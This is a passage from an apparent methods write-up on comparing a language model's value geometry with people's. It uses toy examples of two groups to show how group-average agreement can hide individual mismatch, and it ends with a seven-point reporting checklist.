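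A model can match the whole population and still be wrong about every group in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall figure of 50% right, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

The same can happen with geometries. If a model produces Q's matrix when it plays someone like P, and P's matrix when it plays someone like Q, its average matrix for an evenly divided group matches the group's exactly, even though its correlation with each person is only 0.2.

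Different aims can also favour different models. In a group of nine people like P and one like Q, four models would score as follows:

| What the model produces | Mean score with the ten people | Score with the person like Q |
|---|---|---|
| The group average, for everyone | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| P's matrix, for everyone | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| P's matrix 90% of the time and Q's 10%, at random | 0.86 | 0.28 |
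| Each person's own matrix | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The model that answers at random in the right proportions has the lowest mean score, because it often gives people someone else's view. Yet it would be the best of the four for simulating a survey of strangers. The personal model fits everyone, but it needs information about who is asking, and it gives no single answer when the group needs one, such as a shared set of rules.

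Researchers can measure how common each view is and how well each model fits it, but those measurements can't settle whether a model should follow its user, reflect society as a whole or give small groups extra weight, as the Q-sort study did. Two researchers could accept every number in the table and still choose different models because they disagree about what the model is for or how it should treat minorities.

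### What to report

A study that compares a model's value geometry with people's could report seven things. The figures here are for ten people like P and ten like Q, with error-free ratings.

1. The target and the population. Here the target is each person's own geometry, in an evenly divided group.
2. How well each person's matrix agrees with a repeat measurement. The correlation is 1.0, so none of the disagreement is noise.
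3. How well people agree with each other, shown as a distribution. Ninety pairs correlate at 1.0 and 100 pairs at 0.2, with a mean of 0.58.
4. The best possible mean scores. They are 0.775 for a model with one matrix for everybody and 1.0 for a model with personal predictions.
5. The model's score with each person and each known subgroup, as well as with the average.
6. Whether people who resemble each other get similar predictions from the model.
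7. How the researchers made the model's answers vary, and whether they tested it on new people and new items. Using one fixed matrix, rerunning a prompt and assigning personas are different experiments.

The scores in items 5 and 6 separate four models that a single number could confuse:

| What the model produces | Score against the average | Mean score with individuals | Lowest individual score | Who resembles whom |
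|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group average, for everyone | 1.0 | 0.775 | 0.775 | Undefined |
| P's matrix, for everyone | 0.775 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Undefined |
| Each person's own matrix | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| P's matrix for people like Q, and Q's for people like P | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

For the personal and swapped models, the score against the average uses the mean of the matrices each model produces. The score for who resembles whom is undefined for a model with only one matrix, because it makes the same prediction for everyone.

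The swapped model groups the right people together and matches the group average perfectly, but it gives every person the other group's view of freedom. Researchers therefore need the individual scores even when they have checked who resembles whom.
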